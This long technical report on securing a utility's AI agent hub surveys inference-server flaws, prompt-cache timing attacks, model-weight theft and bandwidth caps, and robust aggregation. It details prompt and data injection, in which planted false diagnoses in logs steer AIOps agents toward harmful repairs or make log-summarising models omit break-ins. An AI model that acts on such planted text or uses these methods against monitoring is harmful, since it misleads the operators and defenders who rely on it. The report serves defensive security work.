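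Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the same mistake spread to vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server as developers copied code between projects, sometimes line by line. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Meta, vLLM, Nvidia and Modular had fixed their versions by June 2025, but Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete.

Later disclosures support that judgement. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published more SGLang flaws involving pickle. In July it published another, in a component that backs up parts of a model.

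On 30 July CERT/CC disclosed six more SGLang flaws, probably the most serious set of the year for inference servers. One let strangers run commands on the server. Another let them copy the whole model if the operator hadn't set an API key, and a third could reveal API keys on a status page. CERT/CC had failed to coordinate with the maintainers, and no fix was available when it published the flaws. It advised operators to keep the server off untrusted networks and switch off any functions they didn't use.

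Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* points out that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide makes the server listen on all of the machine's network interfaces, although by default it accepts connections only from the same machine. Operators who follow the guide can therefore easily expose the server by mistake. The setting also exposes an internal connection that they may not know exists.

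Separate cache software adds another target. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes a flaw in LMCache that unauthenticated attackers could exploit when the LMCache server listened on an address other machines could reach. This flaw also had no fix when the article appeared.

### Error messages that help an attacker

Nvidia's Triton is an inference server that can run many kinds of model. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how a large request could make the server return an error message containing the name of a private memory area. Callers can also name a memory area for their data, to avoid copying it over the network. Triton didn't check whether the area belonged to the caller, so an attacker could submit the leaked name, alter internal data and potentially take control of the server. Wiz reported the flaws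 in May 2025, and Nvidia published a fix in August.

In February 2026, researchers disclosed a vLLM vulnerability that attackers could exploit in two steps. An invalid image first made the server return an error message containing a memory address, which NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* says reduced the attacker's guesses about the program's memory layout from 4 billion to about eight. A specially made video could then exploit a flaw in the decoder. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the attacker only had to send a link to the video in a request to a server that accepted video. At the time, Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks using the vulnerability. vLLM fixed it in version 0.14.1.

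This flaw is the best argument against treating servers behind a gateway as safe. If the distributor let planners submit inspection videos, the gateway would check the planner's key, confirm that the request was within its limits and pass the video link to the server. The gateway could at least replace detailed error messages with a reference number and keep the details in a log, which would have withheld the information an attacker needed for the next step of either attack.

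### Learning about prompts from response times

An attacker can also learn about another tenant's prompts without breaking into anything. Suppose the distributor's legal team asks a model to summarise a confidential letter about buying a substation. The contractor with the billing team's key guesses how the prompt begins and sends the same text. If the answer starts unusually quickly, the text was probably in the cache because someone else had sent it. The guess has to match from the first token, because each stored result depends on all the text before it. A standard template makes guessing easier, since only a name or a date may be unknown.

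Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how often an attacker could recover a token of a private detail by repeatedly guessing from 467 candidates. The attack recovered 92.4% of tokens on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, 33.4% on a model with 8 billion, and 6.2% on one with 1.8 billion. The rates were lower on the smaller models because they process prompts faster, so a cached prompt saves less time. Separate caches for each tenant reduced all three rates to 1% or less.

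*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 API providers and detected caching at 8, 7 of which shared a cache among all customers. Sun and Xiao report that commercial providers now limit caches to one organisation, workspace or account. This protects the distributor from other companies but may not protect its 40 teams from each other, because they may all use the same account through the hub.

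### What separate caches cost

The server stores prompts in blocks, 16 tokens each in vLLM, and finds them again by a hash. To separate the caches, the hub can include a secret value for each team:

k₁ = H(team's secret, block 1)

k₂ = H(k₁, block 2)

vLLM accepts a salt with each request and uses it to compute the keys of its prefix cache. If two teams send the same text with different salts, they get different keys, so neither can find the other's stored results. The gateway should set the salt according to the caller's identity rather than let callers choose their own.

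The server now has to process the same text once for each team. In Yan and Zhang's tests with 500 simulated users, this increased the typical wait for the first token by 44 to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the server could handle about 14 requests a second, compared with about 1.6 times as many with a shared cache. The distributor would probably lose less performance, because colleagues within a team could still reuse each other's text.

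Adding the secret only where prompts start to differ would reduce the loss. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, estimates that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit, though the defence was tested only in simulation. Sun and Xiao object that an attacker could still find out which templates other tenants use.

Yan and Zhang prefer to keep a shared cache and hide its effect on response times. Their system counts how many different guesses arrive after the same sensitive opening. After the first guess, it delays the answers so cached text seems to take as long as new text. This reduced the attack's success rate to 0.2% or less and barely slowed ordinary traffic.

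But Sun and Xiao found that delaying the answer to the guess isn't enough, because an attacker can surround the guess with harmless requests for one token each and time those instead. When a server skips work on cached text, every request waiting behind it moves forward. In one test, 1,024 cached tokens made all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

They measure the attack by its "advantage":

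P(attacker answers "cached" when it is) − P(attacker answers "cached" when it isn't)

Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Against defences that disguised only the answer to the guess, the attack scored 0.96 to 0.99 with a single guess. Sun and Xiao did not test *Mirage*, but the same method would probably work against it because *Mirage* lets the server keep working at full speed. The method would reveal only whether someone had sent a particular text. Recovering an unknown text would still take many guesses.

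The distributor's rate limit might not stop this either. With the server at half its capacity, testing a 1,024-token text took 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. A bucket that holds 60 permits would let them all through. A smaller bucket would help if all the requests used one key, but an attacker could spread them over several.

Adding random delays to every answer also works poorly. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per answer, which would often add more time than the cache saves. Sun and Xiao also prove that tenants within their rate limits can't benefit from other tenants' cached text unless some information leaks, because a tenant can notice any improvement it receives. They tested no commercial service, and extracting information from a server with larger batches would be harder, but the proof doesn't depend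 on either.

The distributor can still share a cache among people who are allowed to read the same material. The maintenance and outage teams could share one because both have access to the site reports, while the legal team gets its own. Most of the repeated text probably comes from the first two teams anyway.

### Making a takeover harder and less useful

The distributor should put its inference servers on a private network and use mutual authentication, in which both machines prove their identity with certificates before exchanging data. A server would then refuse a connection from an infected office laptop, even one on the same network. Internal processes should either accept connections only from the same machine or also require a certificate. An attacker who has taken over the gateway can still connect, because the gateway has a valid certificate.

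Model files need separate protection. Older formats use pickle, whereas safetensors, a format from the AI company Hugging Face, stores only the model's numbers and a description of them. The server must also never fall back on an unsafe format, which SGLang did in one of the six July flaws.

Safe weights aren't enough if other files in the model's folder can run. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-22807*, some versions of vLLM ran Python code from a model's folder at start-up without checking whether the operator had allowed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes vLLM code that overrode the operator's refusal to allow such code for two families of models. The distributor should therefore copy approved models to an internal store, remove any code that nobody has reviewed, and record each file's hash. Servers would load models only from that store. Each new model would take work to add, but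 the servers would never need to download anything from the internet.

The server's processes should run under accounts with as few permissions as possible. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw from the Pwn2Own hacking contest that, combined with others, could let an attacker run code as root, the account with full control of a machine. A low-privilege account wouldn't prevent the break-in, but it would make it harder for the attacker to change the operating system or reach other programs. The model and current prompts would still be exposed, because the inference process needs access to both.

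Image and video decoding can run in a separate process that has no credentials and no access to the model. That process would return only the decoded pictures, so an attacker who took over the decoder with a malicious video would need another flaw to reach the prompts. The separation adds some delay, which matters little for an inspection video but could be annoying in a live conversation.

Blocking outbound connections helps against many of these attacks. An inference server that may contact only the gateway can't fetch an attacker's video or make the callbacks that GreyNoise's decoys recorded. A server that accepts videos attached directly to a request still needs the separate decoder. If planners need to submit links, another machine can fetch and check the files first.

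### How a cap on outbound traffic slows theft

The server has to send out answers, so the distributor can't block all of its outbound traffic, but the distributor can limit how fast data leaves. Copying a model of M bits over a connection that carries R bits per second takes M / R seconds. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

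Ordinary answers need little bandwidth. If the distributor's servers generated 5,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, they would send 0.16 megabits of text per second. Formatting can add much more data, so the gateway should apply it after the text has passed the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that operators can set stricter caps by compressing answers, because text generally compresses better than model weights.

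Thieves can compress the weights too. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16-fold, and after repair its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. The repair used about 0.01% as much training data as the original model. Weight measurements suggest that larger models might compress 100-fold or more, though these measurements were not tests of a repaired large model.

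At 16-fold compression, the 93-day theft takes less than six days, and at 100-fold it takes about 22 hours. If the company has a chance p of noticing on any given day, a thief who needs T days escapes detection with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

If the chance of detection is 5% a day, an intruder has a less than 1% chance of going undetected for 93 days but about a 74% chance over six days. The cap on outbound traffic therefore needs to be low enough to keep the transfer slow even if the intruder compresses the data, and somebody has to investigate unusual traffic. A separate network device should enforce the cap, because an intruder could switch off one on the server itself.

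*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends a "one in, one out" rule, under which a server may send a message only in reply to a request. A thief then has to keep making requests and hide pieces of the model in the answers. For example, 10,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of each answer carrying stolen data, would need more than five years to copy a terabyte of model weights, even if the weights were first compressed 16-fold. Answers containing images, audio or video would have room for much more hidden data.

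Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its model weights, according to its May 2025 report on "ASL-3", a stricter security standard for more capable models. Its security systems can also block suspicious traffic. The company called these controls "preliminary" and "experimental" and gave no figure for the cap. It said that setting the cap had already forced it to learn how data left its systems, and that it eventually wanted limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, since a cap on network traffic can't stop someone from carrying a disk out.

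The distributor gains less from a bandwidth cap than Anthropic does. If the distributor runs a model that anyone can download, a thief has no reason to steal it. The cap also does little to protect small secrets. A 10-megabyte set of site reports gets through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, and a key takes a fraction of a second.

### A flaw inside an attested server

On 8 November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang at NEAR AI, a company that runs models in trusted execution environments. The attacker could run code on one inference server and could have observed that day's requests to it, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that confidential computing protects data from the server's operator but not from a flaw in the software inside the environment. Remote attestation could show customers that the server was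 running the approved software, but that software contained the flaw.

The attacker then moved from the inference server into the company's other systems. They downloaded account details for about 100 users of a retired chat product. They also took chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older deployment that ran outside the protected environment. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had accessed the chat product's stored conversations or uploaded files.

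The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that NEAR AI hadn't given the flaw's catalogue number or the affected versions, so outsiders can't tell whether it was one of the flaws CERT/CC had already disclosed. NEAR AI also hadn't said whether it had contacted the people whose requests went through the server that day.

If the distributor's inference servers could contact only the gateway, an attacker who exploited a similar flaw would still see the prompts on one machine but would find it much harder to reach the company's agents.

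## Protecting the hub's combined picture from false reports

An attacker can mislead the hub without breaking into it. Suppose the distributor's access controls work perfectly, so that only the 11 regional sites can submit condition reports. An attacker who has taken over the computers at two of those sites can still submit false reports with valid credentials. The hub's picture of the network comes almost entirely from what others send it, so false reports can lead to repair crews going to the wrong district during a storm.

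The hub combines three kinds of material:

- Logs and alerts record what machines did. Outsiders can often get their own words into them, because a log records failed requests as well as successful ones.
- Answers and votes come from several agents working on the same question. The hub picks one answer or merges them, so a few dishonest agents may sway the result.
- Model updates come from sites that train a shared model without pooling their data, a method called federated learning. Each site trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes to the model's numbers, which the hub averages. Nobody can tell whether an update is honest by reading it.

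### Planted log entries

Some companies use AI agents to maintain their computers. When something breaks, the agent reads the logs, works out a cause, and proposes or carries out a repair. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* how an outsider can steer such an agent. The attacker sends a public website requests that are bound to fail, such as requests to follow a user who doesn't exist. In place of the user name, the attacker writes a false explanation of the fault and a harmful repair, which the website logs with the error. Enough failed requests set off an alert. The agent then reads the log, where the attacker's text looks like a real diagnosis and repair.

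The researchers tried this on three test applications, with two kinds of agent, two models and three harmful repairs, one of which was downgrading a program to a version with known flaws. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of 180 trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1). The attack worked least often (82%) on a hotel-booking application where outsiders could get only web addresses into the records, because encoding the addresses garbled the text.

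Ordinary prompt injections, which tell a model to ignore its instructions, failed in every trial of the set-up most favourable to them, and the agent recognised an attack in about half of those trials. A false diagnosis is more effective because it seems to help the agent finish its job. Some agents added true details, such as the exact version of the web server, which would make the repair more convincing to a human reviewer. Two prompt-injection filters, from Microsoft and Meta, detected none of the false diagnoses, and a third detected 15%.

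Both models are old. Later ones are much better at resisting planted instructions, but not nearly as good at resisting false data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), planted instructions succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 in 0.2% of cases, while false data succeeded in 49.1%. Meta's filter detected about a third of the instructions but none of the 108 pieces of false data.

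Planted entries can also hide an attack. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that help security staff read logs. Planted text could make a model leave a break-in out of its summary or describe it more mildly. Averaged over several tasks and styles of attack, the planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time with a simple prompt and 11.8% with the best defence. One style succeeded in 96% of the log summaries that GPT-4o-mini wrote without any defence.

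*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that accurate logging makes this possible, because a faithful record of a request includes whatever the attacker typed. Decoys increase the risk by giving attackers somewhere to write text that a defender is sure to read. If the distributor leaves a decoy key in an old script, the alarm should therefore report when and from where someone used the key, but not the text of the request.

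### Removing outsiders' words from the logs

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which takes advantage of the regular format of most log entries:

1. Before the agent goes live, the company sends a harmless marker word through every input that outsiders can reach.
2. A program searches the logs for the marker. With a model's help, it writes a template for each kind of entry that contains the marker, noting which part outsiders control.
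3. When the agent later asks for logs, the defence replaces that part with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that one user caused forty errors.

With this defence in place, none of the attacks succeeded. The agent did its ordinary work almost as well, succeeding in 17 of 36 runs (12 tasks, three runs each) with the defence and 18 without it. However, the researchers only reran their original attacks and did not design new ones to get around the defence. The defence would fail if the company overlooked an input, if a log entry had no regular format, or if the false text came from a compromised tool.

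The method suits server logs because the repair rarely depends on what an outsider typed. It suits the distributor's site reports much less well, because the useful part is what the inspector wrote, such as a note about an oil leak. For these reports, the hub could follow CaMeL and have a model without tools reduce each note to fixed fields, although a dishonest site could still supply false values.

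### Flooding a shared statistic

An attacker who can't add text to the hub's records can still cause events, and enough events will change any statistic the hub computes from them. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes a deployed example, Microsoft's system for choosing which security incidents analysts see first at tens of thousands of organisations.

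The system breaks each incident down into signs, such as the detector that raised the alarm, the attacker's technique and whether an important machine is involved. Rare signs count for more. If N incidents occurred in the past 30 days and n of them contained a sign, its weight is

log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

before adjustments by Microsoft's experts. Suppose that 99 of 1,000,000 incidents contain a certain sign. Its weight is 9.2, using natural logarithms. If an attacker then causes 9,900 harmless incidents with the same sign, the weight falls to 4.6. Microsoft computes the weights from many customers' incidents together, so a real attack with that sign could drop down the list for every customer in the region.

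An attacker might also try to push junk to the top of the list by repeating a sign, but the system limits the effect of repetition. In an incident of average length, a sign that appears f times counts 3f / (f + 2) times its weight, which is 1 for a single appearance, 2.5 for ten and never more than 3. When scoring an alert, the system also keeps only the three rarest signs of each type, so an attacker gains little by stuffing one alert with dozens of labels.

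Freitas and colleagues acknowledge the danger of flooding, and their system checks several types of sign, monitors for sudden changes in frequency, and can revert to an earlier set of weights. In a review covering 1,000 customers, an average of 92.8% of the system's top ten incidents matched the experts' choices, but the evaluation did not include a flooding attack. Monitoring for sudden changes would probably catch a crude flood more easily than one that builds up over weeks. Counting how many customers saw a sign, instead of how many incidents contained it, would force an attacker to set off alarms at many organisations.

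The system ignores any warning sign that isn't in its latest daily update. This prevents an attacker from inventing one to gain priority in the queue, but the system also ignores genuine new warning signs until the next update.

### Averages that a few liars can't move

Suppose each of the distributor's 11 sites reports its number of storm faults, and the hub uses a typical figure to decide how many repair crews to call in. Nine sites report 100 and two dishonest ones report 1,000. The mean is

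(9 × 100 + 2 × 1,000) / 11 ≈ 264

so the company calls in more than twice as many crews as it needs. The median, the middle value when the hub sorts the reports, is 100. A trimmed mean, which drops the two highest and two lowest reports and averages the other seven, is also 100.

Both methods stop working when too many sites lie:

| Sites reporting 1,000 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
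| 2 of 11 | 264 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 of 11 | 345 | 229 | 100 |
| 5 of 11 | 509 | 486 | 100 |
| 6 of 11 | 591 | 614 | 1,000 |

A model update contains millions of numbers, and taking the median of each one separately can produce a combination that no site ever sent. Krum, a rule that Peva Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, instead chooses one complete update that is close to many others. If there are n updates and at most f are dishonest, it gives each update a score:

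score = sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

The update with the lowest score is chosen. With n = 11 and f = 2, each update has seven neighbours. If each fault count is treated as a one-number update, an honest site has at least seven others at distance 0, so its score is 0. A dishonest site's neighbours are its accomplice at distance 0 and six honest sites at distance 900, so its score is 6 × 900² = 4,860,000.

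Krum's guarantee requires

n > 2f + 2

so 11 sites can tolerate at most four dishonest ones. With five, the rule would look at only four neighbours, and each liar has exactly four accomplices. Five identical false updates would all score 0 and beat the honest ones, which always differ a little.

The hub has to choose f without knowing how many sites are dishonest. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the usual theory assumes a fixed, known number, while in practice the number can grow as an attack spreads. If all 11 sites run the same software, an attacker could compromise every one of them through a single flaw.

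### Lies within the normal range

An attacker who controls only two sites can still do some damage by exaggerating less. Suppose the nine honest sites report 80, 85, 90 and so on to 120, with a median of 100. If both dishonest sites report 120, neither report looks suspicious because it is within the honest range, but the median and the trimmed mean rise to 105. The ordinary mean rises only to 103.6, so the robust methods do slightly worse here.

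A 5% error in the number of repair crews is harmless, but a shared model goes through many rounds of training, and a small bias in the same direction every round can add up. Malicious changes are also harder to detect in large updates. Suppose an update has a million numbers and two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each. The squared distance between them is 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100. An attacker who copies an honest update and shifts one number by 1, a hundred times the usual difference, adds only about 1 to that squared distance, so Krum would hardly detect the change. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) mentions a stricter rule called Bulyan, but also later attacks suggesting that robust rules can still fail.

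Robust rules can also discard accurate reports. If a river floods one district, its site may correctly report 1,000 faults while the other ten report 100. The median is still 100, so the company doesn't send its extra crews. *When Latent Agents Lie* describes the same problem for specialist agents that each see different evidence, where an honest agent can be an outlier because it saw something the others didn't.

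The distributor should therefore use the median to estimate what is typical, but keep every site's report and have someone check the unusual ones against other evidence. If a district really has 1,000 faults, customers will be phoning in and the substation that feeds the district will show a drop in load. *HunterAgent* (2026) tested a system that reconstructs attacks from several kinds of record. Planting false network records equal to 5% of the genuine ones cut the system's precision, the share of its findings that were correct, by 8.7 percentage points. Comparing the network records with other kinds reduced the harm.

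Cross-checking works only if the attacker doesn't control all the sources. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a defence that formally assumes at least one trustworthy path for observations remains. The substation's meter should therefore not send its readings through the same computer that writes the site's report.

### Hiding each site's contribution

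The checks described so far require the hub to read every report, and sometimes the senders don't want that. For example, the distributor and two neighbouring companies might want to know their total number of transformer failures without revealing their individual figures. Secure aggregation gives the hub the total and nothing else. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known version in 2017.

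Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. For example, if the true figures for companies A, B and C are 12, 15 and 20, A and B might agree on 40, A and C on 7, and B and C on 31.

- A sends 12 + 40 + 7 = 59
- B sends 15 − 40 + 31 = 6
- C sends 20 − 7 − 31 = −18

The sum is 47, the same as 12 + 15 + 20, because the random numbers cancel out. Real systems draw these numbers from a range so large that a masked figure reveals nothing by itself. They also need a way to recover a participant's random numbers if it drops out, because otherwise some of the masking stays in the total.

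The hub can no longer detect false reports, because it receives only the total. If C reports 1,000 failures instead of 20, the hub receives a total of 1,027. It also can't take a median or run Krum, because both need the individual values.

One defence is a range proof, a cryptographic proof that a number lies between two limits, which doesn't reveal the number itself. In the storm-fault example, a limit of 150 would prevent two dishonest sites from raising the mean of the 11 reports above 109. For model updates, the proof can cover the overall size of the update. Range proofs work well against wild exaggeration, but they take extra computation and can't detect a lie within the limits. The limit of 150 would also exclude the flooded district's true report of 1,000, so the sites would need another way to raise an alarm.

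The aggregator could instead run in a trusted execution environment, which each participant would check before sending its figure. It could then apply any robust rule to the real values and release only the result. But it must reject certain combinations of queries, because someone who gets the total for all three companies and the total for two of them can subtract to find the third company's figure.

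The distributor has no good reason to hide its own 11 sites' reports from its hub, and doing so would prevent it from checking them. Secure aggregation makes more sense for a model that the distributor trains jointly with other companies.

### What a signature on a record proves

False reports can also enter the picture after an honest site has sent them, if an attacker changes or deletes the stored records. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, designed a log format for AI agents that makes such changes detectable. Each machine groups its records into numbered batches and computes a hash for each one:

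bₖ = H(batch number, records, bₖ₋₁)

It then signs bₖ. Changing a record changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. Removing a batch from the middle leaves a gap in the numbers, and the next batch's hash points to one that is missing. The collecting service regularly stores the latest number and hash somewhere else as a checkpoint, so that an attacker can't quietly delete the newest batches. Deletions of batches added since the last checkpoint could still go unnoticed.

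In 500 tests that altered, omitted or cut off stored records, the system detected every change. The signatures and checkpoints added less than one byte per record. The numbering also helps an agent tell an absence of faults from missing data. On a storm night, an empty fault list from the coast might mean that nothing has broken or that the connection is down. He and Yu asked agents 60 times whether a healthy service had suffered faults. With ordinary logs, the agents wrongly blamed the service 26.7% of the time. The new system correctly confirmed in all 60 cases that the service's records were complete and showed no fault.

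The format also keeps free text, such as error messages, apart from the main records, and an agent has to request it separately. Planted instructions fooled agents in 39 of 50 trials with plain text logs and in none of 50 with the new format. In 48 of the 50 trials with the new format, the agent never opened the free text. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The planted texts were also ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't show how an agent would react to a false diagnosis like the ones Pasquini and colleagues planted.

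A signature proves which key signed a record and that the record hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true. He and Yu exclude compromised machines, stolen signing keys and events that no software observed. An attacker who controls a site's computer can make it sign a false "no faults" report, and the signature will still be valid.

An attacker may be able to mislead the defender without falsifying any records. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, argue that cryptography can protect logs well enough to make direct tampering unrealistic. They expect attackers to act on machines they have already compromised, so that accurate records of those actions mislead the defender. At the distributor, an attacker could repeatedly restart a harmless machine at one site, creating genuine records to draw attention away from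 another site.

Signed records are still worth having because they reduce the number of places where an attacker can insert a false report. If someone discovers a false report, the signature shows which site sent it, and the company can then remove that site's other reports from the combined picture and recalculate it.

### Malicious answers among agents

A hub can give the same question to several agents and combine their answers so that mistakes might cancel out. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) tested this approach with malicious agents in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. In their system, a manager splits a task into parts and sends each part to a group of ten agents. For each of 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, the attacker controlled two of the ten agents in one group. The attacker rehearsed false answers on a copy of the system, kept the most effective ones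 and improved them over up to 15 rounds.

The existing ways of combining answers were all vulnerable. Some had the manager summarise all the answers, with or without filtering out suspicious ones. Others chose the answer with the highest confidence score or the best marks from other models. An attacker who knew the honest answers, the rule for combining them and the manager's model succeeded in up to 100% of tasks. An attacker who knew none of this still made a summarising manager give a wrong final answer in 61% of the news tasks, and a specific false answer chosen in advance in 49%.

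Wang and colleagues' own rule, SecMAS, works much like Krum. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar each pair of answers is. With ten agents, at most two of them malicious, it adds up each answer's similarity to the six most similar others and picks the answer with the highest total. This cut the attacks' success rate to nearly zero, even when the attacker knew the rule and designed answers to beat it.

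The experiments are more reassuring than the mathematical guarantee. If every honest answer has a similarity of at least 1 − ε to the correct one, then the chosen answer's similarity to the correct one is more than

1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1))

for m agents with at most f malicious. With m = 10, f = 2 and ε = 0.05, this gives only 0.49, which could describe a rather poor answer. With f = 4 it gives −0.25, which guarantees practically nothing.

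SecMAS also assumes that most agents are honest and that honest agents give roughly the same correct answer. In the experiments, the agents ran on a mixture of six models. If the distributor asks ten copies of one model to read the same false site report, it will probably get ten similar wrong answers, and SecMAS will pick one of them. Using different models helps with mistakes peculiar to one model, but the agents also need different evidence. For example, two could read the site's report while others look at meter readings and customers' calls. Honest agents may then disagree, and the hub should refer the disagreement to a person rather than pick the most typical answer.

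Letting the agents settle the matter among themselves works worse. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. Even without a malicious agent, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. With the better of the two models, mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were. When the researchers added malicious agents, the groups rarely settled on an invalid number, but they often ran out of time without agreeing. Both models were small, so stronger ones may do better, but an ordinary program can count votes in a fraction of a second, and agents can't persuade it to change the result.

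## One hub or several

A hub that checks its reports and limits its agents' permissions can still be a single system that sees and controls everything. The fourth view is that avoiding such a system is the surest protection. If the distributor had several smaller hubs, an attacker who broke into one would get only part of the company's keys and knowledge, and the other hubs could keep working.

In a recent survey of agent systems, Baek and colleagues point out that a design with one decision-making agent concentrates authority and stored information in that agent, while several agents that check each other may cope better with independent errors. But Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Testing each small hub separately would therefore not show that the whole system is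 safe.

### Central controllers in computer networks

Computer networks have already been through a similar change. In a traditional network, each switch decides where to send data. Software-defined networking moves these decisions to a central controller, which keeps a map of the whole network and sends instructions to the switches.

*Software-Defined Networking* (2014), a survey of the field, identified three kinds of threat that exist only because of this change, such as malicious applications running on the controller, and warned that an attack on the controller could easily give the attacker control of the network. A recent case fits this warning. On 30 September 2026, Cisco disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass the login of Catalyst SD-WAN Manager, which companies use to manage the links between their offices. The next day, Palmer (2026) reported in *Critical Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN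 Zero-Day Under Active Exploitation* that attackers were already using the flaw and that it gave outsiders administrator access.

Controllers can also fail without an attacker. *Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (2025), a review of 122 studies, describes software defects as a leading cause of outages in large production networks.

Engineers responded more by spreading the controller over several machines than by giving up central control. *Software-Defined Network (SDN) Data Plane Security* (2018) describes systems such as ONOS, in which controllers in different parts of the network exchange data. *Will SDN be part of 5G?* (2017) reports that other researchers worked out the minimum number of controllers a network needs to tolerate a given number of dishonest ones. The case for splitting a hub is at least as strong, because it has the same weaknesses as a network controller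 and planted text can also mislead its orchestrator.

### How many copies a hub needs

The mildest way to split a hub is to run several copies that agree on each decision. Suppose there are n copies and up to f of them may fail. A crashed copy never answers, so the others must be able to decide after hearing from n − f copies. Two decisions may come from different groups of that size, but the groups overlap in at least

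(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f

copies. If copies only crash, an overlap of one is enough, because that copy remembers the first decision and can block a contradictory second one. This requires n − 2f ≥ 1, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If f copies may lie, the overlap must contain more than f copies, or it might consist entirely of liars. This requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

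The distributor would need three copies to survive one crash and four to survive one copy that sends false messages. To survive two failures of the same kind, it would need five and seven copies, respectively.

The copies of the hub should agree on records, such as which agent has which job and which credentials an administrator has cancelled. One copy should run the orchestrator's model while the others record its plan. If each copy wrote its own plan, they couldn't check the plans by comparing them, because a language model may produce different plans from the same request. Having the other copies record the plan protects the record, but it doesn't prevent them from recording a bad plan.

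Copies also make it easier to steal secrets. If each of four copies has an independent 5% chance of a break-in this year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The distributor could split a signing key so that using it requires several copies. This doesn't work for an ordinary model provider's key, which must be sent whole, so those keys should stay with the broker.

### Why copies fail together

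If three copies of the hub fail independently and each is down 1% of the time, all three are down at once one millionth of the time (0.01³), or about 32 seconds a year. A hub that needs two of the three to agree is down for about 2.6 hours a year, compared with 88 hours for a single copy.

Copies of the same program rarely fail independently. Let d be the share of time each copy is down, and β the fraction of that downtime with a cause that affects every copy. All three are then down for about

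βd + ((1 − β)d)³

of the time. With d = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.1%, or nearly nine hours a year. That is about 1,000 times the first estimate, and a fourth copy would save less than half a minute of it. A login flaw like Cisco's would be present in every copy, so an attacker who could enter one could enter them all.

*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) gives the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of copied faults. On its first flight in 1996, the backup navigation unit ran the same software as the main one and failed for the same reason. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

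Writing the program several times helps, but less than one might hope. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested separately written versions of one program. The versions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, because programmers with similar training misread the same instructions. Later work by Les Hatton suggested that several versions can still be worth having. Public blockchains also use several versions, and a bug in one then affects only the computers that run it, according to *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (2024). The distributor couldn't afford to write its whole hub twice, but it could afford a second version of the small program that checks permissions.

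Hubs that run different software may also depend on the same outside company. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 179 tool servers listed in two public registries. Of the 76 that answered, 65 (85.5%) were on Cloudflare's network. An outage there could cut off most of them at once, even if their users ran several hubs.

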